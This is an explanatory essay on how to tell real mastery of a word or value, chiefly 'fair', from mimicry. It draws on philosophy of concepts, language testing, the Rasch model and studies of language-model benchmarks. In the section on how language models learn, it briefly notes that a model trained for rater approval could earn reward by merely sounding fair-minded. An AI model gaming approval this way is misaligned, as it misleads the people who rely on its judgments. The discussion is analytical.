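# Measuring mastery of a language or of normative concepts, and telling it from mimicry

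## What is it to master a word or a value, and what is it to mimic it?

To master a word or concept is to understand it and be able to use it correctly, in familiar and new cases, for the reasons that make the use correct. To mimic it is to copy patterns of use and so produce what a competent speaker would, without the understanding that normally explains such output. The difference matters to language teachers, developmental psychologists, moral philosophers and, more recently, people who build and test language models, the computer systems behind chatbots. All of them have difficulty telling mastery from mimicry because a good mimic and a competent speaker can say the same sentence.

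Three speakers say "that isn't fair" just as someone cuts a cake into one huge slice and several slivers. The first is a parrot that has lived for years in a house with children and has heard the sentence at many such moments. The second is a Portuguese traveller who knows almost no English and reads the sentence from a phrasebook, where it appears under "Complaints" next to a translation. The third is a six-year-old, who goes on to argue that her brother had the big slice yesterday too and didn't help with the icing. If he had missed yesterday's cake, she would let him have a bit more today. Anyone marking the three on this one utterance would have to give them equal marks.

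In *Parrots*, a chapter on the philosopher Robert Brandom, Wanderer recalls Brandom's question of what separates a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things from a person who makes the same noise. Brandom answers that the person has a concept and the parrot does not. The parrot's noises mean nothing to the parrot, though they may mean something to people who hear them. Responding reliably is not enough for having a concept, since a thermostat responds reliably to cold and iron reliably rusts in damp. Following an earlier philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom explains having a concept through inference. The person who says "that's red" will also conclude that the thing is coloured and that it is not green, and can offer one claim as a reason for another. By that standard, the six-year-old has a good claim to the concept "fair", because her complaint has premises and consequences.

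Some real parrots seem to do more than repeat words, unlike the parrot with the cake, which is stipulated only to repeat them. *Name use by companion parrots* (2026) reports a survey of pet birds in which many mimicked names without treating them as labels, for instance as part of a greeting, while many others used names in appropriate contexts. Judging by the descriptions people sent in, 67% of 45 grey parrots used names appropriately. Such descriptions are weak evidence, and a name is easier to learn than "fair", which has no bearer to point at.

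The traveller knows what unfairness is and could argue about it in Portuguese, but he lacks the English word. He would not recognise it in "a fair price", and he may not know which of the sounds he has just made expresses the complaint. Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, describe the same lack in arithmetic. Someone who gets the right answer to "what is one and one?" by following directions or imitating others does not yet know how to add. For reasonable mastery of addition, they argue, a person must be able to do simple sums as well as recite them. A woman who tries her best to add one and one but writes 1, then 0, then 11 does not have this mastery.

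Bengson and Moffett allow that a child who has only memorised that one and one make two still possesses the concept of addition, because she believes a proposition that contains it. To possess a concept in this sense is to be able to have thoughts that involve it. A girl who believes her teacher's claim that a certain tax is unfair has a thought about unfairness, even if she could not say which other taxes are unfair. Verdejo (2018), in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, treats possession as all or nothing, and requires at minimum that a person can think of the things that fall under the concept as such. He uses "understanding" to mean knowledge of the concept's content, which a person may have without being able to put it into words. Mastery requires more than possession, and it may be partial.

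"Fair" is also a normative concept: people use it to say what ought to be done or what is good or bad. Calling the slices unfair suggests that somebody should cut them again. A person might sort divisions of cake into fair and unfair with perfect accuracy and still see no reason to prefer one division to another. That person would lack something that no speaker could lack with "triangular".

### Three kinds of mimicry

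A parrot repeats a sentence verbatim, and so does a traveller, who also has a translation of it. Each has stored a sentence and an occasion for using it. A new case is usually enough to expose this. If the cake is again cut into equal slices, but the child who baked it gets none, and the tester asks whether things are fair now, the parrot will either say nothing or repeat the old sentence. The tester only has to make sure the case is new, because a speaker with a large enough store of sentences might have an answer ready.

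Recombination of heard patterns is harder to catch. A party guest might have no idea what fairness is but have noticed that "unfair" often appears near "bigger", "more" and "only got". He can use this pattern to make new complaints, so a test that only requires new wording won't expose him. The tester needs cases in which the usual cues point the wrong way, such as a bigger slice for the child who had none yesterday, or equal slices when one child has already eaten two. Pairs of cases that differ either in a relevant fact or only in phrasing work better still. A speaker who grasps "fair" will change the verdict only when the fact changes, whereas the guest will tend to follow the phrasing.

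Some people mimic a value they do not hold. A manager may tell the staff that bonuses must be fair while privately not caring whether they are. He has to understand the word "fair" to convince anyone, so he mimics the value and not the concept. Questions about how to divide a cake fairly won't expose him, because he will answer them all correctly. His conduct is better evidence, especially when fairness is against his interests or he thinks nobody is looking, but even then a patient pretender can keep up the act for a long time.

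### Competence and performance

A test records only what someone says or does on a given day. The linguist Noam Chomsky supplied the standard terms for separating that record from the ability behind it in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a person's knowledge of their language, and performance is their use of it in real situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, free of memory limits, distractions and slips, in a community where everyone spoke alike. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so both a linguist and a child learning the language have to infer from performance the system of rules that speakers have mastered.

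Speakers mostly cannot state these rules. Chomsky thought that people could not even become conscious of most of them, and that people's reports about their own competence could be mistaken, though still useful as evidence. Any English speaker can hear that "that fair isn't" is wrong but would struggle to explain why. Asking someone to define "fair" therefore doesn't test whether they can use the word. The six-year-old might well fail to define it, and the traveller could succeed by reading from a dictionary.

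The slips on Chomsky's list all make performance worse than competence. Mimicry is the opposite, good performance with little competence, and a tester has to allow for both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to machines, arguing that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out. Its example is the false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model may be unable to answer in the required format and still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Comparisons can also be uneven, as when human participants get instructions and practice trials and the models get neither. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry". Language models take in text in chunks, and a model that receives this word as "str", "aw" and "berry" has no direct access to its letters,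 so a mistake about them is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

Interpreting success takes the same care. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), very different systems can produce the same outputs, so good output is evidence of a competence but never enough to establish it. The paper proposes building a system that plainly lacks the competence and checking whether it can match the score. For the parrot's sentence, a tape recorder with a sensor on the cake tin would be enough.

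People seldom apply this caution to one another, and they usually don't need to. A child can't memorize an answer to every possible dispute about cake. If she keeps judging new disputes correctly and can say what would change her mind, by far the most likely explanation is that she understands the concept.

### Rawls's comparison of justice with grammar

Chomsky was writing about syntax. The political philosopher John Rawls made the best-known comparison with values. In section 9 of the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), Rawls assumes that people normally acquire a sense of justice as they grow up. This is a skill in judging things just or unjust and giving reasons, together with some desire to act on those judgments. He suggests that a theory of justice is at first an attempt to describe this capacity. He compares this to describing people's sense of which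 sentences of their native language are grammatical, and cites the opening pages of Chomsky's book.

Rawls points out that the number and variety of such judgments is potentially infinite, so a description of the capacity has to be a set of principles rather than a list of verdicts. Combined with a person's beliefs about the circumstances, these principles would lead to the verdicts and the reasons for them. Someone who merely repeats verdicts verbatim might have only a list. A test of "fair" has finitely many questions, so it can only sample the possible judgments, and what it shows depends heavily on how the tester chooses the sample.

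The principles may also be far from obvious. Rawls expects them to go far beyond the maxims people quote in everyday life, as grammar goes beyond the rules people remember from school, and he thinks they may eventually require "fairly sophisticated mathematics". On this view, the six-year-old's inability to say in general what makes shares fair is only weak evidence that she hasn't mastered the concept. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), who revived the analogy with grammar for moral psychology, stress that grammatical rules let any normally developing human produce and understand a limitless range of sentences without being aware of the rules, and that children acquire them without being taught.

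Rawls also has a rough counterpart to the ideal speaker. He would set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He would keep what he calls considered judgments, which people make in conditions where they can exercise the capacity without distortion. A girl arguing for her own slice of cake stands to gain, so it would be better to ask her about a cake she is not going to eat.

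Disagreement is a problem for the analogy. A speaker who says "I've gotten" and one who says "I've got" speak different dialects, and neither has made a mistake. But if one child holds that the baker should get the most and another that everyone should get the same, they contradict each other, though both may be fully competent with the word. Critics have added that agreement among native speakers settles what is correct in their language, whereas a whole community can agree on something unjust. Rawls left much of this open, taking it for granted that people's principles would, after reflection, either be about the same or divide along a few traditional lines. Few people change their judgments of what sounds right in English because a linguist has shown them an elegant rule, but Rawls expected people to revise some of their moral judgments after weighing rival theories, until their judgments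 and principles fitted together. He called this state reflective equilibrium.

Testers can use native speakers' judgments as the answer key for a grammar test, but if they do the same for a test of the concept of fairness, they will mark down thoughtful dissenters and reward anyone who copies the majority.

A further difficulty is that Rawls includes in the sense of justice an ordinary desire to act on its judgments and an expectation that others will share that desire, while knowing a grammar involves neither. A retired interpreter may never want to speak Russian again and still be just as competent in it. Someone who judges every division of a cake correctly but always takes the biggest slice has the skill Rawls describes without the desire, and asking them to judge more divisions would test only the skill.

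### How language models learn to talk about fairness

A language model learns mainly from text. In pretraining, the model receives a passage, usually of human writing, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, usually by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. If the passage is "he took half the cake and left her the crumbs, which isn't" and the next word is "fair", the penalty is about 0.7 for a model that gave "fair" a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for one that gave it 0.01. After pretraining, developers usually train the model further to produce answers that raters prefer. The raters, who are people or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their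 preferences, and more training makes high-scoring answers likelier. Developers also use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, but a program can't check judgments about fairness in this way.

This procedure does not reward grasp as such. Pretraining rewards predicting what a human writer would have put next, which is almost the definition of mimicry. Training for approval rewards what graders like to read, and a model could earn that reward by sounding fair-minded. The assumption that protects the six-year-old from suspicion also fails for a model, which has processed more arguments about fairness than any person could read, so an answer that looks new may closely resemble something in the training text. Mimicry could therefore explain anything a model says well. A serious alternative is that the model represents the features that make things unfair, since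 this would be one efficient way to predict what people will call unfair across millions of unlike disputes. Training that rewards only prediction could still produce such a model.

For a long stretch of its training to predict text, the language model OLMo 2 handled English grammar well while its answers about what other people believed were not reliably better than guesses. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested openly available snapshots of the model from many points in its training. On a benchmark covering 67 grammatical and related phenomena, the model passed 80% accuracy within 25 billion tokens. On false-belief tasks, it needed at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance, and its results stayed erratic. They got worse during training in the cases where a character really did hold a false belief. The researchers conclude that linguistic form and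 this more practical kind of understanding need to be measured separately. The results from this one model may not hold for others, and the best current systems are far stronger.

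## Does mastery come in degrees, and can the degree be measured?

A six-year-old who complains about an unfair slice of cake usually knows less about fairness than she will at sixteen, so it is natural to say she has partly mastered the concept. Some philosophers have denied that people can have a concept they only partly understand. Much of the argument concerns Tyler Burge's example of a man with arthritis who mistakenly believes it has spread to his thigh, not knowing that arthritis occurs only in joints.

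### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) presents the case in three steps. In the first, a man who has had arthritis for years has many true beliefs about it. He knows that it stiffens the joints, that there are several kinds, and that his wrists and fingers hurt more than his ankles. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

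Burge then imagines the same man living the same life, down to his pains and the words he hears and says, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His use of the word is correct there. Burge concludes that in this second life the man has no thoughts about arthritis, since neither that word nor any other he knows means arthritis. The man is the same internally in both lives, and only the way people around him use the word differs, so what he thinks must depend partly on them.

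In the first step, which matters most for the question of degrees, the man misunderstands arthritis but still has the concept, because he has beliefs about it, most of them true. His response to the doctor supports this, since the doctor's remark would have given him no reason to change his mind if he had been using a private notion that covered thighs as well as joints. Instead he let other people settle where the word applies, which philosophers call deference.

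A boy who thinks "fair" just means "equal" is in a similar position. He objects when his grandmother gives the bigger slice to a cousin who had none yesterday. If she explains that fair shares are sometimes unequal, and he accepts this, he was thinking about fairness all along and was mistaken about it. But if he still insists on equal slices, a dictionary may not settle the matter the way it can settle where arthritis occurs, because he may understand the word perfectly well and disagree with her about what is fair.

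Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) takes a stricter view of what it is to have a concept. It holds that a correct account of what people who have mastered a concept can do fully determines what the concept is. Each concept has a "possession condition", which states what a thinker must be able to do to have it. To have the concept "and", for example, a thinker must find it compelling to infer "A and B" from the separate claims A and B, and to infer each of those claims from "A and B". On this view, someone who doesn't fully understand a concept fails its possession condition and so, strictly speaking, does not have it.

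Peacocke dealt with Burge's patient by setting weaker conditions for describing someone as having a belief. Abath (2020), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, quotes Peacocke's conditions for "red". We can truly say that a person believes something is red if they sincerely say so, know at least that "red" is a colour word, and defer to other speakers about its use. The patient meets similar conditions for "arthritis". Verdejo objects that Burge was making a claim about the man's mind, and that rules about how other people may report his beliefs don't address that claim.

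Verdejo and de Donato raise a dilemma for Peacocke's approach in *Partial Understanding and Concept Possession* (2014). If possession conditions are loose enough to include people with partial understanding, they no longer single out one concept. A condition for "fair" would have to admit both the boy who equates it with "equal" and a girl who thinks that whoever did the work should get everything, and it is hard to name a judgment specific to fairness that both would make. If the conditions require full understanding, the theory applies to very few of the concepts people use.

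Verdejo's later examples make the strict option look unattractive. Many people don't know that sponges are animals, but it would be odd to say that they lack the concept of an animal. Even John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, believed that atoms were indivisible. If this mistake meant that he had some other concept, chemists who say that atoms can be split would not be disagreeing with him. Verdejo therefore accepts that people can have concepts they only partly understand. Theorists like Peacocke must then explain what makes a concept the one it is, and Peacocke's later work seems to allow for partial grasp.

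Appealing to deference does not solve the problem. Wikforss (2017), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts*, distinguishes two kinds of incomplete understanding. She finds it plausible that a person can have a concept without being able to explain it properly, like the six-year-old who can't define "fair". She is more doubtful that someone who can't use a concept competently can have it by deferring to people who can. Supporters of this idea still have to explain how deferring gives someone the concept, and to reconcile it with the thought that a person's concepts capture how things look from that person's point of view.

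### Concepts that nobody has mastered

Deference also requires someone to defer to. Greenberg (2007) argues in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that people can think with concepts that no one has fully grasped. When Isaac Newton developed the calculus, he had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series, but his attempts to explain the concept of a limit were confused, and nobody else at the time could do better. Karl Weierstrass gave a precise definition more than a century later. Peacocke replies that Newton already had an implicit conception of a limit, because he had the abilities needed to understand Weierstrass's definition and recognise it as true.

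Greenberg describes four positions on who must have mastered a concept before a person can think with it. The strictest requires the thinker to have mastered it. A more relaxed one also allows the thinker to defer to people who have, and a third requires only that those people have mastered it collectively, each with a part. On the most lenient position, which fits the example of Newton, nobody needs to have mastered it. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, explains how this could be so. Thinking with a concept means being responsible to a standard that comes with it, and a person can be responsible to a standard without being able to meet it, as a learner driver is with parts of the traffic code.

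Justice is plausibly a concept that nobody has mastered. Many people once thought slavery was just, and it is natural to say that they were wrong about justice rather than right about something else with the same name. Abolitionists were not deferring to the majority, and they had no undisputed experts to defer to. If later generations find comparable errors in present-day views, people today are also thinking about justice without fully grasping it.

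But someone can have false beliefs about which things are just and still understand justice. On Greenberg's own account, mastering a concept means appreciating what makes it the concept it is, which doesn't require knowing everything about the things it applies to. A slave-owner could have understood the word "justice" as well as any abolitionist, but held a monstrous moral belief or deceived himself about the people he owned. Mathematicians can compare Newton's explanations with Weierstrass's definition, but we have no agreed definition of justice to compare people's explanations with. Rawls expected the principles behind people's judgments to be complicated, which makes it more plausible that nobody has mastered the concept of justice but doesn't establish it.

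Greenberg's ethical example is cruelty. On a plausible view, someone who has mastered the concept treats an act's cruelty as a reason not to do it. People who see no such reason still seem to have thoughts about cruelty, and they may know that others disagree without deferring to them at all.

A scale of mastery may therefore have no known top. A tester can still rank speakers on cases that competent people agree about, just as people could compare the heights of mountains before they knew which was the highest.

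### What a speaker can have more or less of

Mastery may also have a minimum, below which a speaker doesn't have the concept at all. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed one, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that a thing has a certain property must also be able to think that it has other properties, and that other things have that property. So a girl who can think that this slice is unfair must be able to think that this slice is stale and that her bedtime is unfair. The constraint is disputed. *The generality of particular thought* rejects two arguments for a strong version of it and defends a weaker version.

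The parrot that squawks about cake fails this requirement, but Burge's patient and the boy who equates "fair" with "equal" both meet it, because it concerns which thoughts a person can have, whether or not they are true. The requirement is therefore at most a minimum for having the concept, and meeting it falls well short of mastery. It is also hard to test, because a tester hears only sentences, and someone who recombines phrases without understanding them can still produce "my bedtime is unfair".

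*Explicating Objectual Understanding* (Baumberger 2019) describes what comes in degrees above such a minimum. Baumberger writes mainly about science and how people understand a subject through a theory, but he includes justice among the possible subjects. He sets one necessary condition, commitment, which means being ready to rely on the theory when a question about the subject comes up. Given that commitment, a person understands the subject better the more fully she grasps the theory, the better the theory fits the facts, and the better her reasons for relying on it. Baumberger allows that a normative theory may be right in some way other than fitting the facts. Stronger commitment does not improve understanding, so a boy who is fanatical about equal slices understands fairness no better than one who holds the same view calmly.

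Baumberger takes grasping a theory to mean being able to use it. He starts from exams, which teachers use to find out whether a student has only memorised a theory and some of its applications or can also apply it to new examples. Following someone else's solution and putting it in one's own words is enough for a minimal grasp, but a good grasp requires solving problems independently.

Context determines how much of this a person needs before others can say without qualification that she understands. A child may count as understanding fairness when the question is who gets the last slice, but the same level of understanding would be inadequate for a judge in a dispute over a will. Baumberger doubts that any formula could combine the three dimensions, because their importance varies with the purpose. In teaching, for example, a good grasp of a simple model is often better than a poor grasp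 of an accurate one.

English speakers also talk about knowing what something is as a matter of degree. Abath points out that it sounds odd to say that Peter "knows in part that" Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*, but fine to say that he knows in part what arthritis is, or that Alice knows this better than he does. According to Abath, Burge's patient knows in part what arthritis is, since most of his answers to the question "What is arthritis?" are true and one is false.

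A speaker's mastery of a single word such as "fair" can vary separately in the range of cases she can handle and the depth of the inferences she can draw. One child may use the word only for food and turns in a game, while another also uses it for punishments, wages and the marking of homework. A child with a wide range may still not see what follows from her verdicts. For example, she may call a division unfair because her brother had a big slice yesterday, but fail to realize that she should reconsider when she learns he was away then.

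Mastery is harder to test in borderline cases. Competent speakers agree about clear cases but hesitate over others, such as whether a child who helped with the icing for two minutes deserves a bigger slice. Someone who finds every case obvious has missed something about the word, so a tester needs to look for hesitation over borderline cases as well as correct answers about clear ones.

Speakers also differ in how much they depend on others. A person who relies on moral testimony, taking all her moral verdicts from a wise friend, might never give a wrong answer. Baumberger compares two climate scientists who use the same model equally well. One can check for herself how good the model is, while the other has to take colleagues' word for it. He thinks the first understands climate change better. Complete independence is not the goal, however, since Burge's patient was right to listen to his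 doctor.

These abilities can develop separately. A lawyer may draw fine distinctions about the fair value of a house and be bad at settling quarrels between children. If two speakers are each ahead of the other in some respect, there may be no good answer to which of them has mastered "fair" to the greater degree.

### How language testers grade

Language teachers have to give marks anyway. The best-known scale is the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which the Council of Europe published in 2001. It has six levels, from A1 to C2, each described by what a learner can do. At A1, a learner can manage simple exchanges if the other person speaks slowly and is willing to help. At B1 she can briefly give reasons for her opinions, and at B2 she can set out the advantages and disadvantages of several options. At C2 she can convey fine shades of meaning even in complex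 situations. The descriptions cover range, depth, precision and independence, and the framework calls speakers at the two B levels "independent users".

The order of the descriptions rests largely on teachers' judgments. In a Swiss project in the mid-1990s, almost 300 teachers rated about 2,800 learners against draft descriptions, and the researchers used these ratings to place the descriptions on a single scale from easy to hard. The levels describe command of a whole language, so a learner at C1 may still have an odd idea of what "fair" means, and a six-year-old native speaker who uses the word perfectly couldn't write the reports expected at C1.

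Sima Paribakht and Marjorie Wesche designed the Vocabulary Knowledge Scale in the 1990s to measure how well a learner knows individual words. For each word, the learner chooses one of five answers: she has never seen it, she has seen it but doesn't know what it means, she thinks she knows what it means, she knows what it means, or she can use it in a sentence. If she gives one of the last three answers, she has to supply a synonym, a translation or a sentence to prove it. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a 5 requires a sentence that uses the word with the right meaning and grammar.

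The Portuguese traveller with the phrasebook could score a 5 by writing "that isn't fair" and copying out the translation. The six-year-old, who can argue at length about cake, might score lower because they can't think of a synonym. This result comes partly from misusing the scale, which Paribakht and Wesche intended for tracking the first stages of learning a word in a second language. Such learners usually have the concept already and need only connect the new word to it, so the scale does not test how well they understand the concept.

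Another method, elicited imitation, measures competence by having a learner repeat a sentence she has heard once. She could parrot a short sentence, so testers include longer ones, of up to 19 syllables in a widely used set by Lourdes Ortega and colleagues. A sentence of that length would be "The girl who baked the cake said it wasn't fair that her brother ate most of it." Hardly anyone can remember 19 syllables of an unfamiliar language as a string of sounds. Someone who knows English understands the sentence and rebuilds it from its meaning, using her own grammar. A weaker learner might say "the girl baked the cake and it's not fair, her brother eat it". In some versions, the learner answers a question about the sentence before repeating it, which gives her memory of the sounds time to fade.

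Elicited imitation works because human memory is limited. A tape recorder would get full marks on a sentence of any length, and a language model can do much the same by copying the sentence from its input. Even with people, the test measures general command of grammar and vocabulary rather than a grasp of particular concepts. A learner may repeat the sentence about the cake perfectly and still think that fair shares must always be equal.

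### The Rasch model

To turn a set of right and wrong answers into a measure of ability, a tester needs some theory of how the two are related. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published one of the simplest in 1960, and the Swiss project used it to order the CEFR descriptions. The Rasch model gives each person an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty, both on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

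P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. If a person's ability equals the item's difficulty, the probability is 50%.

Suppose a girl has an ability of 1. An item of difficulty 0 asks whether it is fair for one of two equally hungry children to get the whole cake. Her ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, so her probability of answering correctly is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. An item of difficulty 2 asks whether equal slices are fair when one child has already eaten two. Her ability is now 1 below the difficulty, so the probability is 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27%. An older child with an ability of 2 would have probabilities of 88% and 50% on the same two items.

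The unit of this scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. One extra logit of ability multiplies those odds by about 2.7 on every item. Testers estimate both abilities and difficulties from a table of who answered which items correctly, looking for the values that make the results most probable. Only differences between these values affect the odds, so testers also have to choose a zero point, often the average difficulty of the items. A short test gives a rough estimate. With ten items of difficulty 0, the standard error of the girl's ability would be about 0.7 logits, so the test could easily fail to separate her from a child whose ability was 0.5.

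If the model holds, the number of correct answers contains all the information the test gives about a person's ability, and it doesn't matter which answers were correct. This justifies reporting a single score. The model requires the items to have the same order of difficulty, with the same gaps between them, for everyone who takes the test.

A tester can check this assumption. If a child answers exactly one of the two cake items correctly, then under the model there is an 88% probability that it was the easier one, whatever the child's ability. If many children in some group get the harder one right and the easier one wrong, a single score misdescribes that group. This requirement is called invariance. It means that a measuring instrument must work the same way regardless of who is responding and which items make up the scale, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes it as the central commitment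 of Rasch measurement.

Suppose a test of the word "fair" has ten items where equal slices are fair and ten where the child who did the baking should get more. A boy who equates "fair" with "equal" gets the first ten right and the rest wrong, and a girl who thinks only work counts does the opposite. Both score ten out of twenty, so the Rasch model assigns them the same ability, although they disagree about every item.

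### Do language models find the same questions hard?

Questions that are hard for one language model are mostly hard for others too. *Zipbench* (2026) reports results for 20 models on each of four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Each model mostly succeeded on questions up to a certain difficulty and mostly failed on harder ones, and the stronger models solved nearly everything that the weaker ones did and more. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this could be because all these models learn mainly by predicting internet text, which may affect their results more than later differences in training do.

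Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested the idea of a single ability on a much larger scale. They analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used an extension of the Rasch model in which questions can also differ in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker models. They estimated one ability for science and mathematics and another for the remaining subjects, and found a correlation of 0.965 between the two. The correlation would be 1 if a single ability were enough. Although 0.965 is very close to that, two abilities still predicted answers better than one.

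Paquin and Jain conclude that the overall MMLU score mixes abilities that should be kept separate. The mixing seems fairly harmless across their whole sample, because the models range from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and almost any two abilities will rise together over such a range. It matters more when choosing among the best models. About 22% of the top 50 models for science and mathematics are missing from the top 50 by overall score.

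A single score may suit tests of conduct less well than tests of knowledge. HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, includes straightforward requests, requests with added context, and requests for copyrighted material. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that models' results on these items don't fit a single underlying ability, though it leaves open how many abilities are involved. If so, two models with the same HarmBench score may be safe in different ways, like the two children who each score ten out of twenty on fairness.

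The language of the test also affects which questions are hard for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of the same items in English and in other languages on a common scale. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of items across ten languages differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On MMLU the figure was 32%, and for Swahili it was 69%. Over both tests, the average shift in difficulty would change the probability of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. The Portuguese traveller would do worse on questions about fairness in English than in Portuguese because he lacks the words. A model's score in Swahili may similarly reflect both its mathematics and its Swahili, and the total does not separate them.

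Models agree much less with people than with one another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, collected exam questions that students had already tried. The set included 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with results from more than 300 students, and over 2,700 from the SAT, a college admission test. The researchers treated more than 20 language models as a class of students and fitted the Rasch model to their answers. The models' order of difficulty had little relation to the students' order, and questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models.

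Li and colleagues also asked the models to predict how difficult students would find each question. The predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulties, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The questions' difficulty for the models themselves matched their difficulty for students even less well. The models' success may partly explain this, since a tester cannot tell which of two questions is harder for models if nearly all of them answer both correctly.

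Comparing people and models on the same test is therefore risky. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that such comparisons are valid only if the items measure the same thing in both groups, and gives an example of a personality test where they don't. The same worry applies to keystone sets, which are small sets of questions that no person who misunderstood a concept would answer entirely correctly. A model may misunderstand the concept in a different way from people, and so could still answer every question correctly.

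Suppose a school has tried out twenty questions about fairness on several hundred children and found that the answers fit the Rasch model. If a new pupil gets fifteen right, her teacher can make a good guess at which five she missed and what she is likely to learn next. The teacher has no basis for either guess about a language model with the same score until someone has checked that the same questions are hard for language models.

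## What do comprehension, paraphrase and new statements each show?

A teacher can test whether a pupil grasps the word "fair" by using it in a sentence and seeing how he interprets it, by asking him to paraphrase a sentence about fairness, or by asking him to say something about fairness that he has never heard. He could pass any of these tests without grasping the word, but each would require a different shortcut, and the teacher would need a different follow-up question to detect it.

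### Comprehension

A comprehension test requires little speech. The test-taker points to a picture, follows an instruction or answers a question about what he has read. Suppose a teacher gives a four-year-old boy eight stickers and tells him to share them fairly with his sister. If the boy gives her four, he seems to have connected the word "fairly" with a way of sharing. The test suits shy children and anyone else who understands more than they can say.

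But the boy may have ignored the word. Adults who hand out stickers and mention a sister nearly always want an equal split, so he might have done the same if the teacher had mumbled. She can find out by giving him eight more and telling him to share them unfairly. If he was going by the situation, he will hand over four again.

Multiple-choice questions can also overstate comprehension, because a test-taker can often reject the wrong answers without understanding the right one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how six leading language models judge a writer's age, and found that they looked more competent in a forced-choice format than when they gave open answers about the same material. A tester who has to use multiple choice can reduce this problem by writing wrong options that share their topic and most of their words with the right one.

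Fluent adults take shortcuts too. Psychologists study these with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The sentence doesn't say that the man hunted the deer, but many readers say afterwards that he did. They know what "hunt" means, but they have settled for the most plausible interpretation, a shortcut that usually works.

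### Paraphrase

To paraphrase a sentence, a speaker has to keep its meaning while changing its wording, which a tape recorder can't do. The easy way is to replace the words one at a time. With a thesaurus, the Portuguese traveller could turn "that isn't fair" into "that isn't just", but the same method would turn "fair weather" into "just weather", which loses the meaning.

Sentences that differ only in word order, such as "Only the baker thought the slices were unfair" and "The baker thought only the slices were unfair", are a better check. The teacher can ask whether each is still true if the baker's brother also thought the slices were unfair. The first would be false, but the second may still be true. Someone who has only been swapping words will produce two very similar paraphrases and won't know how to answer.

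An automatic scorer that measures how many words a paraphrase shares with the original gives full marks to an exact copy. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that measures which combine similarity of meaning with a penalty for copying tend to agree better with human judgment. It also warns that systems trained to paraphrase often learn to produce sentences that sound right but don't keep the original meaning.

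When psychologists had people paraphrase garden-path sentences, the paraphrases contained the same misreadings as the answers to comprehension questions, which suggests that the questions had not caused the misreadings. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) gave language models the same task, and every model did worse at paraphrasing garden-path sentences than ordinary ones. Among the garden-path sentences, the models did best on those whose misreading was implausible, such as a man hunting a child. The researchers suspect that a paraphrase stating such a misreading is too unusual for the models to write. If so, a model can paraphrase a sentence correctly because the wrong paraphrase was improbable, and only sentences with a plausible misreading test its grasp of the grammar.

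### New statements

In the third test, the speaker must give an example, a verdict or an argument of his own. If the answer is good and really is new, it shows that he can use the word beyond the cases he learned it from. A speaker who can't do this may still seem to pass by recombining familiar phrases, as the party guest does when he complains about who got more.

An oral examiner would question the guest about what he has just said. If he complains that Tom got more juice than Ana, she can ask whether it matters that Ana poured hers into a plant, or that Tom's cup is blue, and how much Ana would need for a fair split. Someone who had a reason for the complaint can say which of these facts matter to it. The guest has to make up his answers from more patterns, and eventually they will conflict with his complaint.

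### Why plagiarism is wrong

*Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), by the philosopher Alison Hills, lists the abilities involved in understanding why something is wrong, as opposed to merely knowing that it is. Her *Moral Testimony* (2013) restates the list. If *q* is the reason a moral claim *p* is true, someone who understands why *p* is true judges that *p*, judges that *q* is the reason, and can do six things in suitable circumstances.

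Let *p* be "plagiarism is wrong" and *q* "it is a form of stealing". A student who understands this can:

1. follow someone else's explanation, for instance when a lecturer says that a copied essay takes credit its author earned;
2. explain it in her own words, perhaps as "you're helping yourself to work somebody else did";
3. conclude that plagiarism is wrong, or probably wrong, from the information that it is a form of stealing;
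4. draw a similar conclusion (*p′*) from a similar reason (*q′*) in a case that is not quite the same;
5. give the right reason when someone tells her only that plagiarism is wrong;
6. give the right reason in the altered case as well.

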